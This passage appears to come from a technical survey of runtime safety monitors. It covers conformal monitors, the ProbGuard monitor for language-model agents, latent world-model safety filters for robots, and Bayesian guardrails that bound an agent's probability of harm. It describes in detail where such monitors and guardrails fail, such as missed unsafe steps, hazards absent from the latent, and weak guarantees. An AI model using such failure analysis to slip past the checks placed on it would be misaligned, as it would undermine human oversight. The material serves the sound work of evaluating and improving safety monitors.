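Splitting the interval helps when the manoeuvres lead to clearly different scores. For the rule about the other car, all three manoeuvres were safe and their scores overlapped, so there was little to gain. The separate intervals were probably wider because each had to cover 90% of its own cases, whereas a single interval can leave out the least common scores wherever they occur. The width in the last row is infinite because the robot seldom took two of the routes, which left too few examples for calibration. Coverage dropped slightly below target for some manoeuvres, to 86.6% for one of the car's manoeuvres and 86.2% for one of the robot's routes.

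The separate intervals are most useful when the monitored system makes the choice, because its planner can then avoid the unsafe option. If a pedestrian makes the choice, the monitor still has to consider all the intervals.

### Distances inferred from images

These forecasters all receive the exact state of the system up to the present. The monitors in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) instead receive only images of 64 × 64 pixels, from which a neural network infers distances and other physical quantities. They check rules about the recent past, such as whether the clearance in front stayed large enough over the last few steps, and don't forecast violations.

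The rolling monitor estimates seven quantities at each step, stores the estimates, and combines them according to the rule. Its error margin must cover the worst error in the whole window, so the error margin grows with the window's length. The semantic-basis monitor directly estimates the smallest and largest margins over several fixed windows and calibrates those estimates, which takes 70 outputs instead of seven. A baseline uses the same kind of estimates as the rolling monitor but splits the permitted error rate across all of them.

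In a simulated pedestrian crossing with a 90% target, the rolling monitor had the smallest margin for a two-step window, at 0.21, compared with 0.33 for the semantic-basis monitor and 1.36 for the baseline. For a 17-step window, the semantic-basis monitor had the smallest margin, at 0.56, compared with 2.25 for the rolling monitor and 6.68 for the baseline. The robot was safe at practically every step, but the rolling monitor certified 60% of steps as safe, the semantic-basis monitor 87% and the baseline 36%.

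Hoxha and colleagues also tested the monitors on recorded traffic from Waymo, the self-driving car company. The motion is real, but the images are overhead views drawn from the data rather than camera pictures. The table gives the results for one safety rule, which the traffic satisfied at 96% of steps.

| Monitor | Guarantee covers | Steps certified safe | Share of unsafe steps certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|
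| Baseline | one random moment per run | 30.5% | 1.9% |
| Rolling | one random moment per run | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| Semantic-basis | one random moment per run | 85.0% | 31.9% |
| Rolling | every moment of the run | 46.1% | 0% |
| Semantic-basis | every moment of the run | 52.0% | 0% |

The semantic-basis monitor met its 90% target but missed nearly a third of the unsafe steps. Unsafe steps made up 4% of the total, so these misses amounted to about 1.3% of all steps, well within the permitted 10%. Hoxha and colleagues emphasise the tighter margin and the higher share of certified steps, but the share of unsafe steps missed (last column) matters more for a safety monitor.

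The lower two rows use a stricter calibration, based on the largest error in each run instead of the error at one random moment, so the guarantee covers all the repeated checks together. The stricter calibration eliminated the misses in this test, but the monitors could certify only about half the steps. The traffic satisfied the three hardest rules combined at 34% of steps, but neither monitor certified any of those steps under the stricter guarantee.

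### Estimating the probability of a violation

A different kind of monitor estimates how likely a violation is. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents driven by language models. It uses a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

To use ProbGuard, an expert describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another, and converts the counts into probabilities. In its usual form, it adds one to the count for every physically possible transition, so that those missing from the records don't get a probability of zero. It then calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state,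 and intervenes if this is below a threshold.

Suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. It returns in time with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays away too long, which is unsafe. Once back, it is equally likely to turn the stove off, which ends the danger, or to leave again. If p is the probability of staying safe from outside the kitchen, then

p = 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5p),

which gives p = 0.67. From inside the kitchen, the probability is 0.83. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor would intervene as soon as the robot left.

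This is a point estimate, because ProbGuard uses a single value for each transition probability and adds no margin for the limited number of recorded runs. If the figure of 0.8 came from 60 recorded absences, its 95% range would be roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The probability of staying safe could then be between 0.54 and 0.82, a range that includes the threshold. A robust Markov model keeps such a range for every transition and uses the worst combination, which turns the estimate into an envelope.

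Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate how many runs would be enough to keep the error in the final probability below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The number is between 530 and about 100,000 for the household agent and, under a weaker guarantee, between 185 and 1,016 for the driving tests. They used 30 runs for each task, so neither guarantee applies to their results. More runs also wouldn't correct a poor choice of which facts the model records. If a robot usually returns after fetching a parcel but not after answering the door, a model that doesn't record the errand will average the two probabilities of returning.

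A practical advantage of the estimate over an STL score is that 0.7 means the same for a stove as for a car. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues criticise score-based monitors because a fixed margin of 0.4 can be large for one quantity and negligible for another. Their criticism applies less to the conformal monitors, which learn their margin from errors in the same units as the score and always raise the alarm at zero.

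### Lead times, false alarms and finished tasks

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that predicts the STL score and warns when the prediction falls below a chosen margin. Both ran on the same seven scenarios in a simulator for Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. The table gives the average time in seconds between the warning and the violation. A higher threshold or margin makes the monitor more cautious.

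| Rule | ProbGuard, threshold 0.3 | ProbGuard, threshold 0.7 | REDriver, margin 0.4 | REDriver, margin 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 15.84 |
| Stop at a red light (1) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 3.30 |
| No collision (1) | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Stop at a red light (2) | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 3.53 |
| Stop at a red light (3) | 6.22 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 8.04 |
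| No collision (2) | 12.57 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

ProbGuard's longest lead times are misleading because they come with many false alarms. It flagged no safe runs at a threshold of 0.3, but it flagged 75% of them at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7, which makes its 38.66-second warning at 0.7 useless.

At the threshold that produced no false alarms, ProbGuard still warned before every violation. But three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, and one came 0.01 seconds ahead, less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its calculation. Compared with REDriver at its most cautious setting, ProbGuard warned earlier in two scenarios, later in three, and at the same time in two. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues don't report REDriver's false alarms, so this comparison doesn't show which monitor is better. That would require testing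 both at settings with the same false-alarm rate. None of these studies runs a Markov model and a conformal forecaster on the same data, let alone at the same false-alarm rate.

The household tests measured how an alarm affects the agent's work. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, and carried out simulated chores. After an alarm, ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a description of the risk to its prompt and let it continue.

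| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevented nearly all the unsafe runs but reduced the number of completed tasks by more than four-fifths. Warning the agent at the same threshold let it complete almost as many tasks as stopping it at 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs. A false alarm does much less harm when the agent can reconsider and carry on, so the monitor can use a more cautious threshold. However, warnings change how the agent behaves, and ProbGuard learned its probabilities from runs without them, so after the first warning its estimates are for an agent that ignores warnings.

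## Reachability analysis inside a robot's learned world model

Reachability analysis determines which states a system can reach with the controls it has, and therefore from which states failure is unavoidable. It can show whether a robot could still avoid an accident by acting differently, which a forecast of what the robot will do next does not show.

Suppose a vehicle's speedometer reads 10 m/s, it can brake at 5 m/s², and an obstacle is 11 m ahead. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, so at 10 m/s it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m and stops with 1 m to spare. If the speedometer may be wrong by up to 1 m/s either way, the true speed is between 9 and 11 m/s and the stopping distance is between 8.1 and 12.1 m. A monitor that uses only the point estimate reports a margin of 1 m, while one that uses the envelope has to warn that the vehicle may hit the obstacle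 even if it brakes immediately.

### The worst margin under the best control

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, named after the type of equation it solves, reduces this reasoning to one number for each state. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines the failure set as the states that the system must never enter. A margin function ℓ gives the distance from any state to the failure set, and is negative inside it. The number for each state is its safety value V, the smallest margin that the system will have from then on if it uses the best available controls.

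For the vehicle, the best control is full braking. When it travels at speed v toward an obstacle at distance d, the value is V = d − v²/10. At d = 11 m and 10 m/s, V is 1 m. At d = 8 m and the same speed, the vehicle is still clear of the obstacle, but V is −2 m and no control can prevent the collision.

The value also obeys a rule that links each state to the next:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(state after a) }.

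The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin after the best next action. The vehicle starts 11 m from the obstacle. After one second of full braking, it is 3.5 m away and moving at 5 m/s, so V = 3.5 − 2.5 = 1 m. After one second of coasting, it is 1 m away and still moving at 10 m/s, so V = 1 − 10 = −9 m. Braking is the better action, so the rule gives min{11, 1} = 1 m, the same as the formula.

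If the equations of motion are exact, the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set, because every control leads to failure from any other state. A monitor given the exact state then raises no false alarms. Uncertainty about the state makes false alarms possible again. If the speed is known only to be between 9 and 11 m/s, the vehicle's value ranges from 2.9 m to −1.1 m, and a conservative monitor has to use −1.1 m.

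A safety filter combines such a monitor with a fallback. It lets the robot's usual controller act as long as the next state has a positive value, and otherwise overrides it with the action that has the highest value. With an exact speedometer, the vehicle could coast for another 0.1 seconds before the filter had to brake.

Engineers traditionally calculate V on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables and 10 billion for five. The method also needs equations of motion and a formula for the failure set, and nobody has either for a task such as lifting an open bag of sweets without spilling any.

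### Replacing the equations with a world model

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a latent safety filter based on the value calculated inside a world model. A world model is a set of neural networks that learns from recordings how a robot's actions change what its cameras show.

1. Record images and actions, and label each image as safe or as a failure.
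2. Train an encoder, which compresses each image into a latent, and a transition model, which predicts the next latent from the present one and an action.
3. Train a classifier whose score is positive for the latents of safe images and negative for those of failures. This score replaces the margin ℓ.
4. Use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find a value function and a fallback policy that approximately satisfy the rule for V. All the trials take place in the world model's predictions, so the robot has no further accidents.
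5. In use, predict the latent that would follow the proposed action. If its value is above a small threshold, carry out the action, and otherwise use the fallback.

Every part of the original guarantee now depends on something learned.

| Ingredient | Classical method | Latent filter | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Physical variables | The encoder's latent | The latent omits something that matters |
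| Dynamics | Known equations | Transition model | Predictions are wrong |
| Failure set | Formula | Classifier trained on labelled images | It misses some failures |
| Value | Solved on a grid | Reinforcement learning | The value is only approximate |

The learned V is therefore a point estimate, although the theory behind it describes guaranteed sets. It doesn't measure distance either, because the classifier's training only pushes the scores of safe and failed examples apart. Nakamura and colleagues intervened when the value fell below 0.4 in one test and 0.3 in another. The reinforcement learning discounts the future, which gives extra weight to the present margin. This can only raise the value, so it can cause states where failure is unavoidable to be classified as safe. The error shrinks as the discounting gets weaker.

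To measure the combined error, Nakamura and colleagues simulated a car that drives at 1 m/s and must steer around a round obstacle. This system has only three variables, so they could calculate the exact value on a grid. The latent filter, which received images and the car's heading, classified about 1% of the unsafe states as safe and 3% of the safe states as unsafe. A filter that learned its value from the car's true state made these errors at rates of 5% and 1%. The latent filter's fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where the exact fallback always does, and the other filter's fallback did so from 246. Using the world model reduced accuracy very little here, but its training data covered the whole area and every steering action.

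In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the accident rate from 36% to 20% and raised the rate of successful lifts from 64% to 80%. Nakamura and colleagues also tested a filter that used the same world model to estimate the risk of an accident. With a risk threshold of 0.1, it allowed accidents in 28% of runs. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced the accident rate only to 22%, and the arm failed to finish 70% of its runs.

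They then tested a real arm with an open bag of Skittles. A controller trained on poor demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. A well-trained controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs, both with and without the filter. The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags in colours missing from its training data, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar but the transition model had never learned how they move.

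### Dangers missing from the training data

A gap in the recordings can make a filter too cautious or too optimistic. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model only on straight driving and left turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show excessive optimism, which is more dangerous. Their recordings never showed a car entering one of two forbidden regions. When they used the world model to predict a drive into that region, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere, so a value learned from such predictions is high for states that are unsafe.

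Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent and measure the disagreement between their predictions. Disagreement tends to be low for transitions like those in the recordings and high for unfamiliar ones. They add every transition with high disagreement to the failure set, then learn the value function again. The new filter intervenes while the robot can still avoid an unfamiliar situation, instead of only flagging it once the robot is there.

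Conformal prediction sets the threshold for disagreement, using held-out recordings from the same source as the training data. This guarantees that, in a chosen share of familiar runs, disagreement will exceed the threshold on no more than a chosen fraction of steps. The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar transitions but not missed dangers, because there are no recordings of unfamiliar dangers to calibrate on. In a car simulation whose recordings contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% after Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3.

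They also simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, using 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Accidents | Unfinished | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Known failures and high disagreement | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| The same, with a measure that doesn't separate out random noise | 18% | 28% | 54% |

The measure in the last row does not separate ignorance from ordinary randomness. It prevented slightly more accidents but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished, because more data cannot remove randomness.

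### Networks that agree on the wrong prediction

Networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on ordinary driving and then added a slippery region where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The images still looked familiar, so all the networks predicted the old speed. Their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle, so nothing triggered the filter of Seo and colleagues earlier.

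Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly. At each step, their filter compares the latent it predicted with the latent of the new image. It uses the recent errors to choose a radius, then searches for the lowest value among all latents within that radius of the next prediction. This restores an envelope around the point estimate, like the range of speeds for the braking vehicle.

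The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts it after each step and doesn't require the steps to be exchangeable. If the target is for the error to exceed the radius on 20% of steps, the filter keeps an adjustable error rate that starts at 20%. With the step size used in the paper, this rate falls by 4 percentage points whenever an error exceeds the radius, which makes the next radius larger, and rises by 1 point whenever an error stays inside. One error outside the radius therefore offsets four inside it, which keeps the long-run share of errors outside near 20%. A fixed maximum radius, calibrated on earlier runs, limits how far from the prediction the search can go, although some latents within that limit may still correspond to no real situation.

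The guarantee is weak over short runs. With the settings for Cao and Bansal's simulated arm, at least 95% of runs will have errors outside the radius on no more than 0.3T + 17 steps, where T is the length of the run, provided the runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. That allows 47 such steps in a run of 100. The guarantee also covers prediction errors, not accidents. The value function was trained in the same faulty world model, so even the lowest value within the radius can be too high. Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

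Cao and Bansal's filter still did well in practice. They had a real arm tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and replayed recorded successes and failures under four filters, 480 runs in total. When they delayed the images, their filter rescued at least twice as many failing runs as any other. When they jerked the tomato out of the pan, the disagreement filter also rescued many runs. The disagreement filter had the fewest accidents in a simulation with altered timing and delayed images, but it often left the arm stuck. Cao and Bansal's filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, which is within the arm's limit of 67. Its main limitation is that the radius can grow only after the filter has observed an error, which may be too late if the first bad prediction leads directly to an accident.

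Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, put the envelope around the measured state instead. They simulated a drone with a hanging load that had to fly through a gate, passed a zonotope of possible states through the encoder, and checked the worst case in the resulting latent set. The drone flew through cleanly in 5 of 5 attempts, compared with 1 of 5 when the filter checked only the best estimate and 2 of 5 when it subtracted a fixed margin. The set check was only slightly more cautious than the point check: a safety condition passed in 44.4% of evaluations, compared with 48.5%. A fixed margin worked poorly because the gap between the two checks varied up to twelvefold across the three safety conditions.

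Five flights per method is a small sample. The guarantee covers the encoding of the set but not the drone itself, because the transition model's worst error was larger than the method can tolerate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present the safety improvement as an experimental result.

### What the latent leaves out

Disagreement, prediction error and the value are all functions of the latent, so none of them can respond to a physical quantity that the encoder has discarded. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) give the example of a cart that moves along a track, up to 2 m either side of the centre, while balancing a pole. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and rate of rotation but drops the cart's position and speed.

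They simulated two runs with the pole in the same starting position. One cart started at rest in the centre of the track, and the other started 1.5 m off centre, moving at 0.5 m/s. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is or how fast it moves, so the latents and control inputs were identical throughout. One cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other left the opposite end after 9 seconds. Between those times, only one run had failed. Any monitor that reads only latents and inputs must still give the same output for both. Prediction error doesn't help, because a model can predict these latents perfectly.

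The set of physical states that share a latent is itself an envelope, and a monitor that has only the current latent cannot narrow it further. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian measure how far true safety can drop within this set. They trained 30 pairs of small encoders on the full state of the cart and pole, and required one encoder in each pair to keep the cart's position recoverable. On a scale from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at its end, the median estimated drop was 0.80 for the ordinary encoders and 0.03 for those with the requirement. The error in predicting latents did not reveal this difference, and was slightly larger on average for the encoders with the requirement. However, calculating the drop requires the true state, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have.

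A safety filter can fail because the robot's sensors don't measure the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax on a hotplate and lift it before the wax overheated. With a colour camera and a thermal camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20. When the world model was trained to predict thermal images from colour ones, the filter again lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But it did so at widely varying temperatures, often much too early, because the robot still could not measure the heat.

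In a second task, the robot had to avoid spilling rice while pouring from an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of it. Kim and colleagues calibrated the filter on 50 recorded spills so that it would allow about 12% of them. With a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14% of trials, whether or not it had a touch sensor. Calibration had equalised the spill rates, so the lack of touch data led instead to more refusals of harmless pours. With an empty bottle, the filter allowed 60% of pours with the touch sensor and 18% without it.

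### A block that only the camera can detect

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much of this conservatism comes from the latent. They simulate a ball in a U-shaped maze, with one block placed at random in each run. The robot's own sensors report the ball's position and velocity, but the block appears only in the camera images. A planner proposes actions of five pushes each, and when the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. An action is hazardous if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows.

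Latents are lists of continuous numbers, so two recorded situations almost never have exactly the same latent. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap of a latent is the share of recorded safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. The following small example has 100 safe actions and 10 hazards.

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
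|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, and 60 of the 100 safe actions are in those cells, so the overlap is 60%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and must accept none of the recorded hazards has to refuse all of B to stop the one hazard there, and all of C to stop the other nine. It therefore also refuses the 60 safe actions in those cells. It can accept all of A, so it doesn't need to refuse any other safe actions. The same argument works for any number of cells, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse.

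Requiring zero misses makes the measure sensitive to isolated hazards. If the filter in the example were allowed to accept one hazard in ten, it could accept cell B and refuse only 10% of the safe actions. The result also depends on cell size. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any latent, so latents can be compared fairly only when their cells are equally fine.

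Mootz and colleagues used 900 cells, from 100 groups of latents and nine groups of actions, to compare three designs:

- The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels.
- The jointly trained latent comes from a world model that also learned to predict the safety labels.
- The safety latent comes from a separate encoder trained only on the labels. The planner continues to use the original world model.

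The deployed filters use a small classifier instead of cells. The classifier scores each latent and action, and conformal calibration on 598 held-out hazards sets the threshold so that the filter accepts a new hazard with a probability of at most 2%. The planner is the same in every case.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
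| Hazards accepted, all causes | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards accepted, caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The filter on the planner latent met its target, accepting 1.8% of all hazards, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block because its latent did not represent the block. The guarantee was valid, but it applied to the average over all hazards, most of which came from the walls. The two rates imply that block hazards made up at most about an eighth of the total. An operator who looked only at the overall rate would have no reason to suspect that the filter could not detect the block.

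To confirm the cause, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and action. Only the block's position differed, making the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner latent made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It rejected the action in 484 pairs and accepted it in the other 116, so it accepted 116 hazards. The filter on the jointly trained latent got both scenes right in 10% of pairs, and the filter on the safety latent did so in 86%.

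The block was clearly visible in the images that all three encoders received. But a world model learns to predict its own next latent, which it can do well without representing the block. Adding the safety labels to its training changed little. Calibrating the planner-latent filter separately on block hazards would reduce those misses to the target, but the filter would then have to refuse the same pushes even when the block is somewhere else.

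### What the overlap predicts

The latent with the lowest overlap also gave the least conservative filter, but overlap doesn't set a minimum on the share of safe actions refused by the filters that Mootz and colleagues deployed. The planner latent had an overlap of at least 96%, yet its filter refused only 30% of safe actions. This is possible because a trained classifier can separate safe actions from hazards within a cell, and because the calibrated filter may miss 2% of hazards. Small differences in overlap also mean little, since the jointly trained latent had a slightly lower overlap than the planner latent but its filter refused slightly more safe actions.

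A high refusal rate can result from a poor classifier as well as from a latent that lacks information. Mootz and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the full state, including the block's exact position, and it refused 26% of safe actions. The safety latent's filter refused only 16%, even though the latent contains no more information than the full state, presumably because the relevant information is easier to learn from in the latent's 20 numbers.

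The advantage of the safety latent also depends on how many misses are tolerable. With a target miss rate of 0.2% instead of 2%, the filter on the safety latent refused 28% of safe actions, compared with 67% for the planner latent and 64% for the jointly trained latent. With a target of 20%, all three filters refused about 4%.

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of runs ended with the ball touching a wall and 11% with it touching the block. The filter on the safety latent kept the share of goals at 72% and reduced these contacts to 6% and 1%. The filters on the other two latents often stopped the ball for so long that the run ended before the ball reached the goal. They also had fewer contacts in total, 4% for the planner latent and about 1% for the jointly trained one, compared with 7% for the safety latent. The safety latent can have more contacts because the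 guarantee limits the share of hazards that the filter accepts, not the share of runs that end in a collision, and a ball that keeps moving meets more hazards. The safety latent reached 33 percentage points more goals than the planner latent, with 3 points more contacts, so the choice between them depends on how harmful a contact is.

The results come from one simulated maze and one kind of world model, with a single training run each for the planner latent and the jointly trained latent. The calibration used random actions, but the planner chooses its actions to reach a goal, so its hazards may not be exchangeable with those from random actions. The 2% guarantee therefore applies to the recorded random actions, not to the runs in which the team counted goals.

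*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) deals with a similar problem by calibrating twice. It first uses conformal prediction to decide when to switch to the fallback. It then collects new runs with the finished filter in control and calibrates on the smallest margin in each, which gives a guarantee for whole runs under the behaviour that the filter produces. In the maze, it would be simpler to recalibrate on hazards that the planner proposes. A 2% target needs at least 49 of them, which is easy in a simulator, but labelling each one on a real robot could mean letting the collision happen.

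## Upper bounds and averages for the probability that an agent causes harm

The safety filters for robots rely on a single learned model of the world, so an error in that model can make a dangerous action look safe. A more cautious monitor keeps many models and calculates how dangerous an action would be under each. The hidden state is then which model, or theory, is true.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops the mathematics of a monitor called a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio contrasts this with the usual safety tests, which are only spot checks, so a system that passes them may still behave badly in a situation that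 nobody tested.

### Three theories and one action

A theory's weight is the probability that it is true, given the data so far. The designers choose its starting value, called the prior weight. After each observation, the guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of that observation under that theory, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose three theories remain, and an agent proposes an action.

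| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The last column adds up to 0.035, which is the average probability of harm. A guardrail that uses this average with a threshold of 0.05 allows the action. If the weights are right, the average is the best single estimate, and actions like this one would cause harm in 3.5% of cases. But if theory B is true, the risk is 0.2, almost six times the average.

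Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote gives the wrong answer if that member is in the minority. The highest estimate of the probability of harm from any member can't be too low, but using it would let one member block an action, however implausible that member's view. Their guardrail therefore uses the highest probability of harm among the theories that are still plausible.

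It ranks the theories by weight to decide which are plausible. A theory stays in the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The ratio of these weights is 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082, for B and 0.02 for C.

| α | Plausible theories | Upper bound | Decision at a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.02 | A, B and C | 0.9 | Block |
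| Above 0.02, up to about 0.08 | A and B | 0.2 | Block |
| Higher | A | 0.001 | Allow |

In the last row, the "upper bound" is far below the average. Only the most probable theory is left, so the rule now gives a point estimate that is less cautious than the average.

### What the propositions guarantee

One proposition covers independent observations from a fixed source. It assumes that the theories form a finite or countable list, that no two are identical, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero. The guardrail uses the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, which is C in the example. After enough observations, this theory's probability of harm is never below the true probability. By then the true theory has the largest weight, so any theory with a lower probability of harm also has a smaller product, and the rule can't select it.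 However, the proposition doesn't give the number of observations needed, so an operator can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions. The proposition for dependent data relies on the true theory's weight being unlikely to fall far below its prior value. One divided by this weight is a positive number whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Therefore, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. So with a probability of at least 95%, the true theory's weight never falls below a twentieth of its prior value.

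Let δ be the permitted probability of failure. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays in the plausible set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is in the set, the upper bound holds for every action the agent considers, however often the guardrail checks. By contrast, the conformal forecasts of rule violations needed exchangeable runs and covered only one checking time, fixed in advance.

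If A, B and C began with equal weights, a 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Theory C would then stay in the set, and the bound would be 0.9. With α at 0.05, the bound is 0.2, but the guarantee falls to just under 85%.

### A gambling machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has a known list of ten zeros and ones. Its average reward is the number of places where both its list and a hidden list of the same length have a one, and each pull adds random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all the theories start with the same weight.

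If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The levers with the highest rewards are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and ends early if the guardrail blocks every lever. The table summarises the results over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
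| True probability, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Near zero at low thresholds, frequent at 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over all theories | Zero at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few, even at higher thresholds | Low, because it blocks almost every action |
| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes more | Similar to the average, sometimes less |
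| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, but early deaths reduce it at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Theory with the largest product | Few | Low |

Even when applied to the true probability of harm, a threshold of 0.1 per pull doesn't prevent deaths, because the risk accumulates over an episode. If each of 25 pulls had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of episodes would end in one. Keeping the risk for a whole episode below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per pull.

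The plausible set had no clear advantage over the average in this test. But the test favours the average, because the guardrail's prior weights were exactly right. The guardrail assumed 1,024 equally likely possibilities for the hidden list, and the program drew the list at random from those same possibilities with equal chances. The plausible set should be more useful when the prior weights are poor, which the experiment didn't test.

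In a separate test, an agent pulled levers at random with no guardrail and no explosions, and the team checked how often the upper bound was above the true probability of harm. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, the proposition guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. For larger values of α, the bound was still above the truth far more often than the proposition requires. But for levers with a true probability of harm of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large. As before, the average obscured the errors that mattered most, because the bound did better on less dangerous levers.

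### Harm compared with giving no answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that uses the average instead of the highest plausible value. The guardrail relies on a predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. The training data distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X", so that the network learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The predictor is "disinterested" because its training rewards agreement with the posterior (the probabilities that follow from the prior and a fixed dataset) and never the effects of an answer on the world.

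The guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the system gives an answer, p, and if it gives none, p₀. It then calculates the rise in log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)).

If the rise in log-odds reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. Suppose p is 0.035, as in the example. If p₀ is 0.001, the rise is 3.6, but if p₀ is 0.03, the rise is only 0.16. With a threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds, the system would withhold the answer in the first case and give it in the second, where most of the danger exists even without the answer.

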